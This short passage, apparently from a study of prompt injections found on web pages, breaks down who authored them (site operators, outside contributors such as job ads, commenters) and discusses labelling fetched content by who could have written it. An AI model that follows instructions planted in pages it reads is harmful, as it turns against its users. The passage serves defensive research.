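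Site operators wrote about 81% of the injections in the main search. Another 18% were in material from outside contributors, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in comments and similar posts. GitHub records which account posted each comment, so it can give each one its own level. A program that fetches an ordinary web page usually can't separate the operator's text from a visitor's, so the page's label has to account for anyone who could have written on it.
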